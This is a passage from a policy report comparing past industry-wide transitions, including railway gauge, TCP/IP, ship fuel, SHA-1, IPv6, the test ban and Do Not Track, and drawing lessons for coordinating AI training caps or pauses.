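But political pressure could itself put members at a competitive disadvantage. Texas bars public bodies from contracting with companies that boycott the energy industry, and its attorney general reviewed whether alliance members could keep underwriting the state's public bonds. A bank that stayed in the alliance risked losing that work to one that had left. Leaving carried no formal penalty, so a bank under this pressure gained by leaving even if all the others stayed.

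The departures then encouraged more. Barclays said it left because most of the global banks had already gone and the alliance no longer had the membership to support its plans. Barclays may have had other reasons too, but its explanation fits a rule that is worth keeping only if others keep it.

The alliance's members had barely changed their lending, so we can't learn from it how long companies would keep a very expensive rule. A training cap would cost AI developers far more than the alliance seems to have cost its banks, so competition would probably put pressure on it sooner. It could also face the same legal attack, since critics already describe Amodei's proposed limits as a cartel.

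## Which industry-wide changes succeeded on a single date, and why?

In 1886 railways across the American South changed the width of their tracks in two days. A cartel organised the change, which was one of the largest joint transitions on record. Later changes in computer networks, shipping and the web also met a deadline.

### Southern railways change gauge, 1886

The first American railways served local needs, and each railway's chief engineer chose its gauge, the distance between the rails. By the early 1880s most of the country had settled on 4 feet 8½ inches, but most southern track was 5 feet wide. Where the two gauges met, a steam hoist lifted each car while workers swapped its wheels. The mismatched cars then had to run slowly and could tip over on curves. Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, reports that one southern railway spent $33,355 on these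 breaks in gauge in 1885, 21 per cent of its net income.

If a railway at the edge of the South had converted alone, it would only have moved the break in gauge to the other end of its line, while an interior railway would have created a new break. Gross models the problem as a game between two connecting railways, illustrated here with made-up numbers. Suppose conversion costs each railway 5. The border railway saves 3 by converting alone, because freight to its own stations no longer needs the hoist. If both convert, the border railway saves 10 and the interior one saves 7. If only the interior one converts, the extra break costs each of them 6. Each cell lists the border railway's net payoff first.

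| | Interior railway converts | Interior railway keeps 5 feet |
|---|---|---|
| Border railway converts | 5, 2 | −2, 0 |
| Border railway keeps 5 feet | −6, −11 | 0, 0 |

This is a coordination game because neither side gains by converting alone, and once both have converted, neither gains by going back, which would cost money and create a new break.

The border railway could also convert first, at a loss of 2, and count on the interior one to follow. Gross accepts that the South might have changed this way without a cartel, though perhaps later and more slowly. The Illinois Central and the Mobile & Ohio, both outside the cartel, had already converted on their own in 1881 and 1885. They put pressure on their competitors and showed them how to convert.

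Most of the South's track belonged to members of the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, a cartel the region's carriers had formed in 1875 after a series of price wars. It fixed freight rates, allotted each carrier a share of the traffic, and audited members' accounts. Members refused to exchange long-distance freight with railways that would not join. At the cartel's convention in July 1885, members agreed to convert their track the following year. They met again in February 1886 to commit to a date and a gauge. They chose 4 feet 9 inches, which matched an important northern connection and was close enough to the standard for trains to run on both.

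In the weeks before the change, the railways prepared their tracks and took some cars and locomotives out of service to adjust the wheels. All traffic stopped on the evening of 30 May. Teams of hired workers then moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track, and trains were running again on 1 June. Gross puts the total cost at at least $1.2 million, about $31 million in 2019 money. The share of southern track that standard trains could use rose from 29 per cent in 1885 to 92 per cent in 1887. By 1889 only 6 per cent of the track still had a different gauge.

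The railways took freight from the steamships, which the breaks in gauge had never affected. Gross compares traffic on 52 routes from northern ports to southern towns. On the shorter routes, where the hoists had made up more of the cost of a journey, the share of freight that travelled all the way by rail rose from 40 to 56 per cent. Total shipments grew no faster on these routes than on the longer ones, at least up to 1890.

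Customers got better service but did not pay less. Of the 468 freight rates that Gross tracked from March 1886 to July 1887, the few that changed rose slightly. Investors seem to have expected the railways to keep the savings. By the end of June, shares in the Louisville & Nashville, the South's largest railway, had returned 17 percentage points more than expected from the market's movements. Shares in interior railways did not make a similar gain, although the border lines could not have benefited fully without those railways.

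Gross argues that price-fixing let the railways keep the gains from the change and also helped to bring it about. Without price-fixing, railways that competed for the same freight and all converted would have had to cut their rates as their costs fell, so they could not have recovered the expense. In his model, competing railways therefore never convert together. But the model assumes that they offer identical services and undercut each other until nobody makes a profit. Railways with some protection from competition could have recovered part of the cost, so the meetings may have mattered more than the price-fixing.

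For AI companies, the case supports both sides of the antitrust argument. Competitors who could meet and make binding plans solved a problem that had troubled them for years, but the organisation that let them do so also stopped their customers from sharing the savings. A waiver that let developers agree on safety limits but not on prices would be meant to allow useful coordination without that harm to customers.

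### The ARPANET changes protocol, 1983

The internet grew out of the ARPANET, a research network funded by the US Department of Defense. The ARPANET's computers, called hosts, communicated through a protocol called NCP, which was inadequate for the radio and satellite networks the department was also developing. TCP/IP, which the internet still uses, replaced NCP.

Every organisation with a host had to write or obtain new software for it. In *NCP/TCP Transition Plan*, Postel (1981) expected about 200 hosts at the start of 1982 and 250 a year later. A host with only the new protocol could not communicate directly with one that had only the old, so users had to go through a relay, a third computer that had both. To fetch a file, they logged in to the relay, copied the file there, and then copied it to their own machine.

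Postel estimated the load on the relays by multiplying the number of hosts that had only the old protocol by the number that had only the new one. With 178 old-only hosts and 2 new-only hosts, the load is 356. With 85 and 45, his forecast for September 1982, it is 3,825. If the original 200 hosts had split evenly, it would have been 10,000. He called these figures speculative, but they show why a gradual change can be most troublesome halfway through. A host with both protocols needs no relay, and Postel expected most of the existing hosts to run both for a while, so they could switch early without losing contact with anyone. Their owners still had to pay for the work.

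The date was imposed on the owners. In 1980 Major Joseph Haughney of the Defense Communications Agency, which ran the network, told them that the Office of the Secretary of Defense had ordered the change. Haughney (1980) explained in *ARPANET Newsletter* that government sponsors handled the funding and his agency controlled access. Postel's plan of November 1981 set the deadline at 1 January 1983 and asked every organisation to start work by January 1982. A month before the deadline, Johnson and Muuss (1982) reminded readers of their mailing list that the date was "rock solid" and that unconverted hosts would lose access.

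The Department of Defense was a gatekeeper, a party that controls something all the others need and can deny it to anyone who doesn't follow the new rule. It could enforce the deadline through the ARPANET's switches, the machines that passed data between hosts. According to btw.media's *the flag day that changed authority governance after tcp ip cutover*, the operators rehearsed on 1 October 1982 by making the switches reject NCP traffic for four hours. A host that tried NCP received a notice that communication was "administratively prohibited". Two 24-hour rehearsals followed, on 15 November and 13–14 December.

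The rehearsals could expose programs that still depended on the old protocol while there was time to fix them. They also temporarily cut users off. At Carnegie Mellon University, notices collected in Nedved and Lamb's *Arpanet Protocol Thread* (1982) warned that three computers would lose ARPANET service during the October test and that mail would be at least four hours late. Nedved had assumed that the operators would run the test on a weekend.

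On 1 January 1983 the switches began to drop NCP traffic for good. Cerf's *the Jan 1 1983 cutover to TCP/IP on the ARPAnet* (2013) reproduces a message in which Andy Malis, who wrote the code for this, described it as a simple filter. In the same email discussion, Braden recalled that the day was almost a non-event for the main computer at the University of California, Los Angeles, which had run both protocols for years. At another Californian institute, the operations manager worked around the clock for several days to fix faults in the new software.

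The change was far from complete that day. *Summary of Smallberg Surveys* (Westine, Smallberg and Postel, 1983) reports how many hosts accepted a remote login over TCP. On 28 December, 95 out of 314 did. A week later, 151 out of 315 did, and by 22 February the count was 190 out of 325, or 58 per cent. Westine and colleagues thought 89 per cent was the highest share to expect, because some hosts did not offer the service. As btw.media points out, others may have been switched off during the test, and the list included computers on networks that the agency did not control. Still, the number of hosts accepting logins rose by more than half in the week of the deadline, after falling slightly over the previous fortnight.

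Organisations that were not ready could apply for an exception if they justified it in detail and gave a schedule for converting. Those that had already lost access could apply by post. In January the agency published a list of 44 network addresses that could still use NCP. Of these, 25 were due to convert by 1 February. All but one had an end date no later than 1 May, whereas hockey's exemption for veterans had lasted until each player retired. Terminals on the network could also reach old hosts until the end of January, and the University of Delaware relayed mail between the two protocols.

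### Ships change fuel, 2020

The railways and computer operators had little reason to go back once everyone had changed. Shipowners, by contrast, faced a prisoner's dilemma, because each could save money by burning dirty fuel whatever the others did. Sulphur in ship fuel produces air pollution that harms people's lungs, and removing it makes the fuel more expensive. In early 2020 the cleaner fuel cost roughly $300 a tonne more, so a ship burning 50 tonnes a day could save about $15,000 a day by breaking the rule.

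Refineries had little reason to produce large amounts of cleaner fuel until ships would buy it, and ships could not all switch until refineries produced enough. A common date also gave both a reason to prepare.

In 2008 the member governments of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, agreed to cut the sulphur limit for ship fuel from 3.5 to 0.50 per cent in 2020, with the option of waiting until 2025 if there was too little low-sulphur fuel. In October 2016 they confirmed 1 January 2020, which gave owners and refineries just over three years to prepare. The thousands of companies that had to change did not need to agree with one another, because the IMO set one date for all of them.

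Inspectors in port can check a ship's fuel records and test samples from its tanks, but they cannot easily tell what it burned in mid-ocean. The IMO therefore also banned ships from carrying non-compliant fuel for their own use from 1 March 2020, so that having the wrong fuel in the tanks was itself a violation. Scher and colleagues propose tracking AI chips for a similar reason.

Ports could also exclude ships that broke the rules. A ship has to stop at a port to load and unload, and port authorities can detain it for a violation. The treaty requires them to treat ships from non-member countries no more favourably than others, so an owner could not escape the limit by registering a ship in a non-member country.

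The IMO received only 55 reports in 2020 of ships that could not obtain compliant fuel, from a world fleet of more than 60,000. That suggests the fuel was available, but a captain who was secretly breaking the rule would not have filed a report. Satellites provide a more independent check, because sulphur from ships' exhaust brightens low clouds and leaves visible tracks in them. *Global Reduction in Ship-Tracks from Sulfur Regulations for Shipping Fuel* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2022) found that these tracks fell to a record low in 2020. The pandemic's disruption of trade explains part of the fall, but the drop still suggests that most ships complied.

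Owners could also keep using the cheaper fuel if they installed a scrubber, a device that washes sulphur out of the exhaust. More than 4,000 ships had one by the end of 2020, and these ships were exempt from the ban on carrying high-sulphur fuel. The option probably made the rule easier to accept, because owners could choose the cheaper method. But many scrubbers discharge the dirty water into the sea, and some ports have banned this. An AI safety rule that offered developers an alternative would need a check that the alternative did not move the harm elsewhere.

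### Browsers refuse SHA-1 certificates, 2017

When someone visits a secure website, the browser checks a digital certificate showing that the site is genuine. A company called a certificate authority signs a short fingerprint of the certificate, computed by a hash function. If an attacker can produce a harmless certificate and a fraudulent one with the same fingerprint, the authority's signature on the first is also valid for the second.

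For years the usual hash function was SHA-1. Researchers showed in 2005 that it was weaker than its designers had intended, and a safer family, SHA-2, already existed. But websites that switched early gained little security, because an attacker could still impersonate them with a forged SHA-1 certificate as long as browsers accepted SHA-1. These sites also lost visitors whose old devices could not read the new certificates.

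A browser maker that rejected SHA-1 certificates before its competitors did risked losing users to browsers that still opened the old sites. Mozilla ran into a related problem in January 2016, when its Firefox browser began rejecting newly issued SHA-1 certificates. Users whose antivirus software inspected web traffic by generating such certificates could no longer reach secure sites, so Mozilla temporarily withdrew the change.

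The web moved away from SHA-1 certificates through a series of deadlines, with the consequences of delay growing at each. The few companies that make the main browsers announced their plans years ahead. Microsoft said in 2013 that Windows would stop accepting SHA-1 certificates for websites in 2017. Google began to mark affected sites as less secure in late 2014, starting with those whose certificates would last longest. Browser makers and certificate authorities agreed that the authorities would stop issuing SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016. Chrome and Firefox stopped accepting existing ones in early 2017, and Microsoft's browsers followed in May.

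Some organisations were late. In 2016 Mozilla let the certificate authority Symantec issue nine more SHA-1 certificates for the payment company Worldpay, because thousands of card terminals could not yet use SHA-2. Facebook and Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other sites, had asked for a broader exception to protect people with old phones and computers, many of them in poorer countries. Facebook estimated that 3 to 7 per cent of browsers could not use the new certificates. The browser makers kept to their timetable. In February 2017 researchers at Google and a Dutch institute produced two files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint, proving the attack was practical.

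### The move to quantum-resistant cryptography

The web now has to make a bigger change than replacing a hash function, because a large enough quantum computer could break the mathematics behind most of today's encryption and digital signatures. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first three replacement standards in August 2024. Its draft timetable would phase out the older methods between 2030 and 2035. The US National Security Agency has said that most new equipment for national security systems must support the new methods from 1 January 2027.

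Encryption is the easier part. Someone can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once a quantum computer is able to, so a site and a visitor who both use the new method are safer immediately. If either lacks it, they fall back on the old one, so they don't have to change on the same day, like ARPANET hosts with both protocols. In October 2025 Cloudflare reported that more than half of the web traffic it handled from human users already had this protection.

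Signatures have the same problem as SHA-1, because a site with a new certificate can still be impersonated as long as browsers accept the old kind. The new signatures are also larger. One of the standard ones is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common signature today, and a browser may have to download several each time it connects to a site. Browser makers can refuse the old certificates only once nearly all sites and devices can use new ones.

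Nobody has proved that the replacements are secure. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate NIST was still considering, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. A similar attack on one of the chosen standards would force everyone who had adopted it to change again. AI systems that are good at mathematics could make the discovery of such an attack more likely, or help designers find weaknesses before people depend on a scheme. Because of this uncertainty, many engineers want systems that let them replace one method with another without rebuilding everything.

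### What the successful changes had in common

In all four changes, a single institution or a few organisations could set the timetable. The changes differed mainly in who paid and how easily others could detect a party that had not changed.

| Change | Who set the timetable | Main cost of changing | How others could detect a party that had not changed | What it lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway gauge, 1886 | Members of one cartel | At least $1.2 million in total | Its trains could not run on neighbouring track | Direct connections |
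| TCP/IP, 1983 | The Department of Defense | Writing and testing software | The switches recognised the old protocol | Access to the network |
| Ship fuel, 2020 | Governments, through the IMO | More expensive fuel for as long as the rule lasts | Port inspections and fuel samples | Freedom to sail, if a port detained it |
| SHA-1, 2014–17 | A few browser makers | New certificates, and visitors with old devices | The browser read the certificate | Visitors |

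A training cap would be most like the fuel limit, because both need continuing inspections. It would probably be harder to enforce, since a shipping company that cheats only saves money on fuel, whereas an AI company that cheats might gain a lead over the whole industry. A ship also has to enter a port, but a developer that already owns enough chips may not need anything more from a gatekeeper.

Browser makers are private companies, and they could get websites to replace SHA-1 certificates without a law or court order. Their threat to reject those certificates was credible only because users depended on their browsers and the main competitors were moving in the same direction. If one popular browser had promised to accept SHA-1 indefinitely, the others would have found it harder to refuse.

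These changes also had long preparation periods. The railways switched about ten months after their first decision, and the ARPANET about fourteen months after its plan was published. Shipowners and websites had around three years. Such long lead times suit a planned change to a technical standard better than a pause after a failed safety test, when developers might have only days to respond. Developers could still agree on the procedure and rehearse it in advance, much as the ARPANET's operators did.

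All four cases were chosen because they succeeded, so they cannot show how often joint transitions succeed or prove that gatekeepers cause success. Suppose organisers attempt 100 such changes, 80 of them with a gatekeeper's help, and one in ten succeeds with or without one. Eight of the ten successes would then have had a gatekeeper, even though it made no difference. Anyone who looked only at the successes would probably credit the gatekeepers. Testing whether gatekeepers matter also requires looking at attempts that stalled, such as the internet's long move to the address system IPv6.

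## Which industry-wide changes stalled, and how?

An industry-wide change can stall because the parties failed to coordinate or because the change was not worth making. In the second case, better coordination would not have helped, and perhaps nobody should regret the failure. The five changes described here each stalled in a different way, and the second explanation fits some of them much better than others.

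### The nuclear test ban: a few hold-outs block everyone

The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, on 10 September 1996. Thirty years later it is still not in force. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that this is because the treaty takes effect only 180 days after ratification by all 44 states listed in an annex, which had nuclear power or research reactors, so any one of them can stop it from binding the rest.

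The nuclear test ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 specific countries have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel signed but never ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, saying that it was matching the American position and would not test unless the United States did. Indonesia was the last of the 44 to ratify, in February 2012, according to Global Issues' *UN chief appeals for countries to sign nuclear test-ban treaty* (2021). Tonga became the 179th party in 2026, but it is not one of the 44, so the treaty came no closer to taking effect.

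The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature with a condition that India had already refused to meet. It could not take effect until India and other named states ratified it. In June 1996 India said it would not join, and in August it blocked agreement in the conference negotiating the text, partly because of this condition. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which passed it by 158 votes to 3 with the condition unchanged.

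Even if each of the 44 states had been 95 per cent likely to ratify, independently of the others, the chance of all 44 doing so would have been about 10 per cent. Refusals also encouraged other refusals. Pakistan said it would not sign unless India did, and China had little reason to ratify before the United States. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. According to the Arms Control Association, President Obama said in 2009 that he would seek the Senate's consent "immediately and aggressively", but he did not.

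Having to give up testing explains India's refusal well, since India wanted to test and did so in May 1998. Pakistan followed the same month, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. It is a weaker explanation for the largest nuclear powers. Russia's last known test was in 1990, America's in 1992 and China's in 1996, so they have already given up most of what they would lose under the treaty, except the option of testing again. Some American senators feared that the country might one day need to test to keep its warheads reliable, and doubted that monitors would catch small tests by other countries.

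The UN Secretary-General said in 2021 that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had created an "almost universally adopted norm" against testing. The norm has force partly because nuclear explosions are hard to hide, and the treaty's monitoring network detected all six North Korean tests. It also has force because a country that tests gives its rivals an excuse to do the same. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 tests and China 45, so China would probably learn more from a new round. Each country has a reason not to test as long as it expects the other not to.

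That expectation has weakened. President Trump has accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, has warned that if any country resumes testing, others could follow. The treaty provides for on-site inspections that could help settle such accusations, but only once it is in force. The hold-outs have therefore made restraint harder to verify, though they have not prevented it. A halt to AI training would suffer more from a lack of inspections, because training produces no shock wave that can be detected from a distance.

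### American metrication: no date and no duty

In 1971 the US National Bureau of Standards recommended that the country change to metric units over ten years under a national plan. Congress passed the Metric Conversion Act in December 1975 but left out the ten-year target and made conversion voluntary. The Act created a 17-member board to plan and educate, but gave it no power to require anything. Because the law set no deadline that anyone could miss, the problem was visible from the day the president signed it.

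In 1977 the Federal Highway Administration proposed metric road signs, but dropped the idea within months because the public objected. President Reagan closed the U.S. Metric Board in 1982. Congress tried again in 1988, when it called metric the "preferred system" for American trade and told federal agencies to use it in their own business by the end of 1992 where practical. State highway departments began to design roads in metric units because they expected a deadline for federally funded projects. Congress postponed that deadline, then removed it in 1998, and most states went back to feet and miles.

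Australia started its change to metric in 1970, also with a board and much voluntary cooperation. But the Australian board agreed a timetable with each industry, and the governments kept to fixed dates for converting what they controlled. Weather forecasts switched to Celsius in September 1972. Workers replaced most of the country's road signs within about a month in July 1974. The board closed in 1981 with most of its work complete.

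Australia had more to gain from going metric than the United States did, because it was a smaller economy and its main trading partners used metric units or were adopting them. The American wine and spirits industries are a better comparison. Federal regulators required metric bottle sizes for wine from 1979 and for spirits from 1980, and both industries complied. The standard American wine bottle still holds 750 millilitres. American companies could evidently switch when regulators set a date.

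This does not prove that a general change to metric units would have been worthwhile, and cost explains the failure to convert better than it explains the failure of the test ban. A company can get much of the benefit of metric units by converting alone. American car makers, which built and sold cars around the world, began converting in the 1970s without waiting for anyone else. A builder who bought and sold only in the United States had little to gain even if the whole country converted, and would have had to replace tools and retrain workers. Using two systems can also cause errors. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one team's software supplied figures in pounds of force and another team's software expected metric units. But such accidents are rare, and most Americans never had a strong reason to want the change.

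The lack of a deadline would do more harm to a rule like a training cap, where each developer gains little until the others adopt it too. If developers promised only to adopt a cap "over time", each could wait for the rest without breaking its promise.

### IPv6: old and new coexist for decades

Every device that communicates over the internet needs an address. IPv4, the version of the internet protocol that the ARPANET adopted in 1983, allows 2³² addresses, or about 4.3 billion. Engineers realised in the early 1990s that these would run out. In December 1995 they published the first specification of a replacement, IPv6, which allows 2¹²⁸.

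IPv4 and IPv6 cannot communicate directly. A website that offered only IPv6 in 2000 would have been unreachable for almost everyone, so early adopters had to run both. They paid for new equipment and training, and had two sets of faults to fix. They also still needed IPv4 addresses, which IPv6 was supposed to make unnecessary. The Department of Defense had ended a similar overlap on the ARPANET by blocking the old protocol. The internet now consists of tens of thousands of separately owned networks, and nobody can block IPv4 on all of them.

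Meanwhile, network operators found a way to serve more devices with the old addresses. A home router has one public address, and the devices behind it have private ones that work only inside the home. When a laptop requests a web page, the router replaces the laptop's private address with its own public one, attaches a number called a port, and records which device that number belongs to. When the reply arrives, the router looks up the port and sends the page to the laptop. There are about 65,000 port numbers, so one address can serve many devices, and internet providers later began sharing one among many households.

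Address sharing was the earliest sign that the move to IPv6 might stall. Engineers had described it in May 1994, a year and a half before the first IPv6 specification, and any network could adopt it without waiting for others. Sharing makes it harder for one home computer to connect directly to another, and a website that blocks one abusive user may shut out everyone who shares the address, but it was good enough for most customers. Companies that needed more addresses could also buy them from others. In February 2024 Amazon's cloud business began charging half a cent an hour for each public IPv4 address, or about $44 a year, which is an annoyance for a small customer but too little to justify rebuilding a network.

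When the central pool of unused IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011, well under 1 per cent of Google's users reached it over IPv6. The share was about 10 per cent at the start of 2016 and between 45 and 50 per cent in late 2025. By then it was above two-thirds in France, Germany and India, but below a fifth in Spain. Much of India's rise came from Jio, a mobile operator that launched in 2016 with few IPv4 addresses for the hundreds of millions of customers it sought. Established companies with plenty of addresses had less reason to hurry. Even a network whose customers all have IPv6 must give them a way to reach the many websites that have only IPv4.

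Whether IPv6 was worth its cost depends on how long the change takes. Suppose a network spends 10 a year to run IPv4, 12 to run both protocols and 9 to run IPv6 alone. If everybody finishes in two years, each network spends an extra 4 and recovers it over the next four years. If the change takes thirty years, each spends an extra 60 and needs another sixty years to recover it. A network that expects a slow change is therefore right to delay, which slows the change further, even though a quick change might have benefited everyone.

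### Do Not Track: adoption in name

Advertising companies track people by recognising the same browser on different sites. Do Not Track was a browser setting that let people ask not to be tracked, by adding a short message to every page request. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, backed the idea in December 2010. Firefox and Internet Explorer introduced the setting in early 2011, and all the main browsers had it by the end of 2012.

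Browsers adopted the signal very quickly, but it did nothing unless the company receiving it chose to act, and in 2011 nobody had agreed on what that company should do. This was the earliest sign that browser adoption might have little effect. Browser makers could send the signal without losing money, and the companies that stood to lose money had not yet accepted any definition of it.

In September 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium set up a working group to write a technical standard for Do Not Track, a browser signal that lets people ask websites not to track them. Privacy campaigners wanted companies to stop collecting records of what a person did across different sites. Advertisers wanted to keep collecting the records but stop using them to choose which advertisements to show. In February 2012 the advertisers' trade group, the Digital Advertising Alliance, promised at a White House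 event to honour a browser signal, but its rules kept exceptions for market research and product development.

In May 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal, which asks websites not to track the user, unless the user turned it off. Advertisers replied that a default setting did not express the user's choice, and the W3C working group's draft standard also said that the signal should reflect the user's preference. Roy Fielding, an editor of the draft, wrote a change to the Apache web server software that made it ignore the signal from Internet Explorer 10. In October the Digital Advertising Alliance told its members that they did not have to honour that browser's signal.

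The default mattered so much because the advertisers' promise to obey the signal would cost them little only if few people sent it. Suppose an advertisement earns half as much without tracking. If 10 per cent of users send the signal and companies obey it, their revenue falls by 5 per cent. If 60 per cent send it, revenue falls by 30 per cent.

The alliance left the working group in September 2013. Yahoo stopped honouring the signal in 2014, and Microsoft stopped turning it on by default in 2015. The working group closed in January 2019 without producing an official standard. Apple removed the setting from Safari a few weeks later, partly because trackers could use the signal to help tell browsers apart. Mozilla removed it from Firefox in 2025.

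Each advertiser earned more by tracking people whatever its competitors did, so the advertisers were in a prisoner's dilemma, and a common starting date for the change would not have helped. The users who would have gained had no way to make the companies comply. A newer signal, Global Privacy Control, has done better in California, where the law defines what it means and requires many companies to obey it. In 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things. Another California law will require browsers to offer such a setting from January 2027.

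A promise by AI developers to pause after a failed safety test could turn out the same way if each company decided for itself what counts as failing.

### The shipping climate framework: postponement at the decision point

The IMO, the UN shipping agency, brought in its 2020 sulphur limit on schedule but has twice postponed a decision on a much more ambitious rule, the Net-Zero Framework. The framework would make ships emit less greenhouse gas per unit of energy they use. Gabbatiss (2025) describes its two targets in *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero*. The easier target is a 4 per cent cut in 2028, rising to 30 per cent in 2035, and the harder one rises from 17 to 43 per cent over the same period. Owners would pay $380 a tonne for emissions above the easier target and $100 a tonne for those between the two. The money would fund rewards for clean fuels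 and help for poorer countries.

In April 2025 the IMO's members approved the text 63 to 16, with 24 or 25 abstentions depending on the count. They were due to adopt it formally that October, but on 17 October they voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to adjourn for a year.

Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn just after Brazil asked for a vote on the framework. Under the IMO's rules, a procedural motion comes first, as Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation* explains. Postponement was also easier to win. With 106 countries voting for or against, adjournment needed 54 votes, while adoption would have needed two-thirds, or 71. A government that did not want to reject the framework publicly could vote for more time. Seas At Risk, which campaigned for the framework, says that some countries that voted to adjourn or abstained did not oppose it.

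China, India and Panama had supported the IMO's Net-Zero Framework in April but voted to adjourn in October, and Japan, Greece and Cyprus abstained, according to S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025). Turnout also affected the result. CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net-Zero Framework* counts 127 delegations in the October vote, up from 103 in April.

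The United States had spent six months trying to stop the framework. Beveridge & Diamond's *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* describes how US threats grew. On 9 April 2025, two days before the approval vote, the US walked out of the talks and warned of "reciprocal measures" against countries that supported charges on its ships. It repeated the warning in August, and on 10 October it listed possible penalties for supporters, including sanctions, port fees and visa restrictions on ships' crews. In E&E News' *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules*, eight anonymous Europeans said national delegates had reported threats of personal consequences. That claim is harder to check than the public statements because the sources are unnamed.

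A Finnish delegate quoted in Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero* said that American lobbying focused on small islands and on countries where many ships are registered. The second group was especially important because countries with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn an IMO vote by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). Supporters therefore had reason to fear that a narrow victory would not last.

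The talks went better when they resumed in April 2026. In *Global green shipping deal still on course, say advocates*, Dialogue Earth reports that delegates said American pressure had eased, and that observers thought slightly more than half of the voting countries wanted to keep the framework as the basis for negotiation. By September, some observers estimated support for a central system of charges and rewards at two-thirds or more, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided*.

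But delegates had also begun to renegotiate the text. A working group failed to agree on a new version in late November, and several delegations argued that the IMO's pollution treaty did not allow mandatory payments. The IMO had set aside Friday 4 December for the adjourned session to reconvene and vote on adoption, but on Monday 30 November it reassigned that day to its regular committee, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026).

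The week ended without a decision, but members approved an outline for further talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the outline as weaker than the framework. It replaces the two targets with one, which would split into two at an unspecified later date. It would also let an owner who missed the target invest in clean-shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, and perhaps earn a return on the investment. Tonga complained that the outline was "simply delaying the major fights til the next session". Talks resume in April 2027. The rules were originally planned for 2028, but MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* reports that they could start in 2029 at the earliest, with 2030 as the first year in which ships must comply.

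The framework would have been expensive, though less so at first than its opponents implied. A tonne of ordinary fuel oil causes roughly 3.8 tonnes of emissions, including those from producing it. In 2028 a ship that changed nothing would have paid $380 a tonne on 4 per cent of its emissions and $100 a tonne on another 13 per cent. That is about $107 per tonne of fuel, or 22 per cent of the $484 that S&P Global reported as the Singapore price in September 2025. The equivalent amount of sustainable methanol cost $1,897, so most owners would at first have paid the charge or chosen a cheaper alternative. Researchers at University College London estimated that the rules would raise the cost of transporting goods by about 5 per cent in 2028 and at least 20 per cent by 2035. Delegates from Dominica and Papua New Guinea feared that this would raise prices in countries that import much of what they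 consume.

These costs explain why oil exporters opposed the framework throughout, but not why other countries changed sides. Governments had already seen an official study of the likely costs when they approved the text in April. The American threat, however, grew between April and October. The industry itself wanted a rule. The International Chamber of Shipping, whose member associations represent owners of about 80 per cent of the world's merchant fleet, said both times that it was disappointed by the delay.

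The first signs of trouble were visible the week the text passed, despite the 63 to 16 vote. The United States had already threatened retaliation, and Saudi Arabia had insisted on a vote in an organisation that prefers consensus.

Delay may also make agreement harder, because each new ship that burns oil gives its owner a reason to want a weaker rule. Large ships last about 25 years, and owners who don't know what the rule will be keep ordering ones that burn oil, as World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) warns.

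In shipping, a powerful opponent put pressure on the countries that wanted to join, and the same could happen with an AI treaty. Scher and colleagues' proposal calls for pressure in the other direction, from coalition members on countries that stay out.

### Signs of each kind of failure

Two of the changes stalled even though, as in the successful cases, a body had the power to set a deadline. Congress declined to set one for metrication. The IMO has the legal power to set one for its framework but has not had enough votes from its members to do so.

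| Form of failure | Case | Earliest visible sign | Was the change not worth its cost? | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few hold-outs block everyone | Nuclear test ban | A state whose ratification was required refused before the treaty opened for signature (1996) | True for states that wanted to test, less so for those that had stopped | Not in force, with 9 of 44 required states missing |
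| No date and no duty | US metrication | The law left out the recommended ten-year target (1975) | Probably true for many domestic businesses | Voluntary, with both systems in use |
| Old and new coexist for decades | IPv6 | Each network could share old addresses without waiting for others (1994) | True of a slow change, perhaps not of a quick one | Incomplete, with about half of Google's users on IPv6 at the last count |
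| Adoption in name | Do Not Track | Browsers sent a signal that had no agreed meaning (2011) | True for advertisers, but not for users who wanted privacy | Abandoned, with a legally backed successor in California |
| Postponement at the decision point | Shipping climate framework | A major power threatened supporters, and approval needed a vote (April 2025) | True for oil exporters, but it does not explain why others changed sides | Undecided, with talks due to resume in April 2027 |

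## What makes a joint change less fragile?

Twenty-four countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to protect the ozone layer. Every United Nations member later ratified it, and by 2010 governments reported that they had stopped producing the main chemicals it covers. The treaty gave governments several reasons to join, and researchers disagree about which mattered most.

### The Montreal Protocol

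Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from radiation that causes skin cancer. A country that gave up CFCs alone would have paid the full cost of doing so, and other countries' emissions would still have destroyed ozone. Its factories might also have lost business to foreign factories that kept using CFCs.

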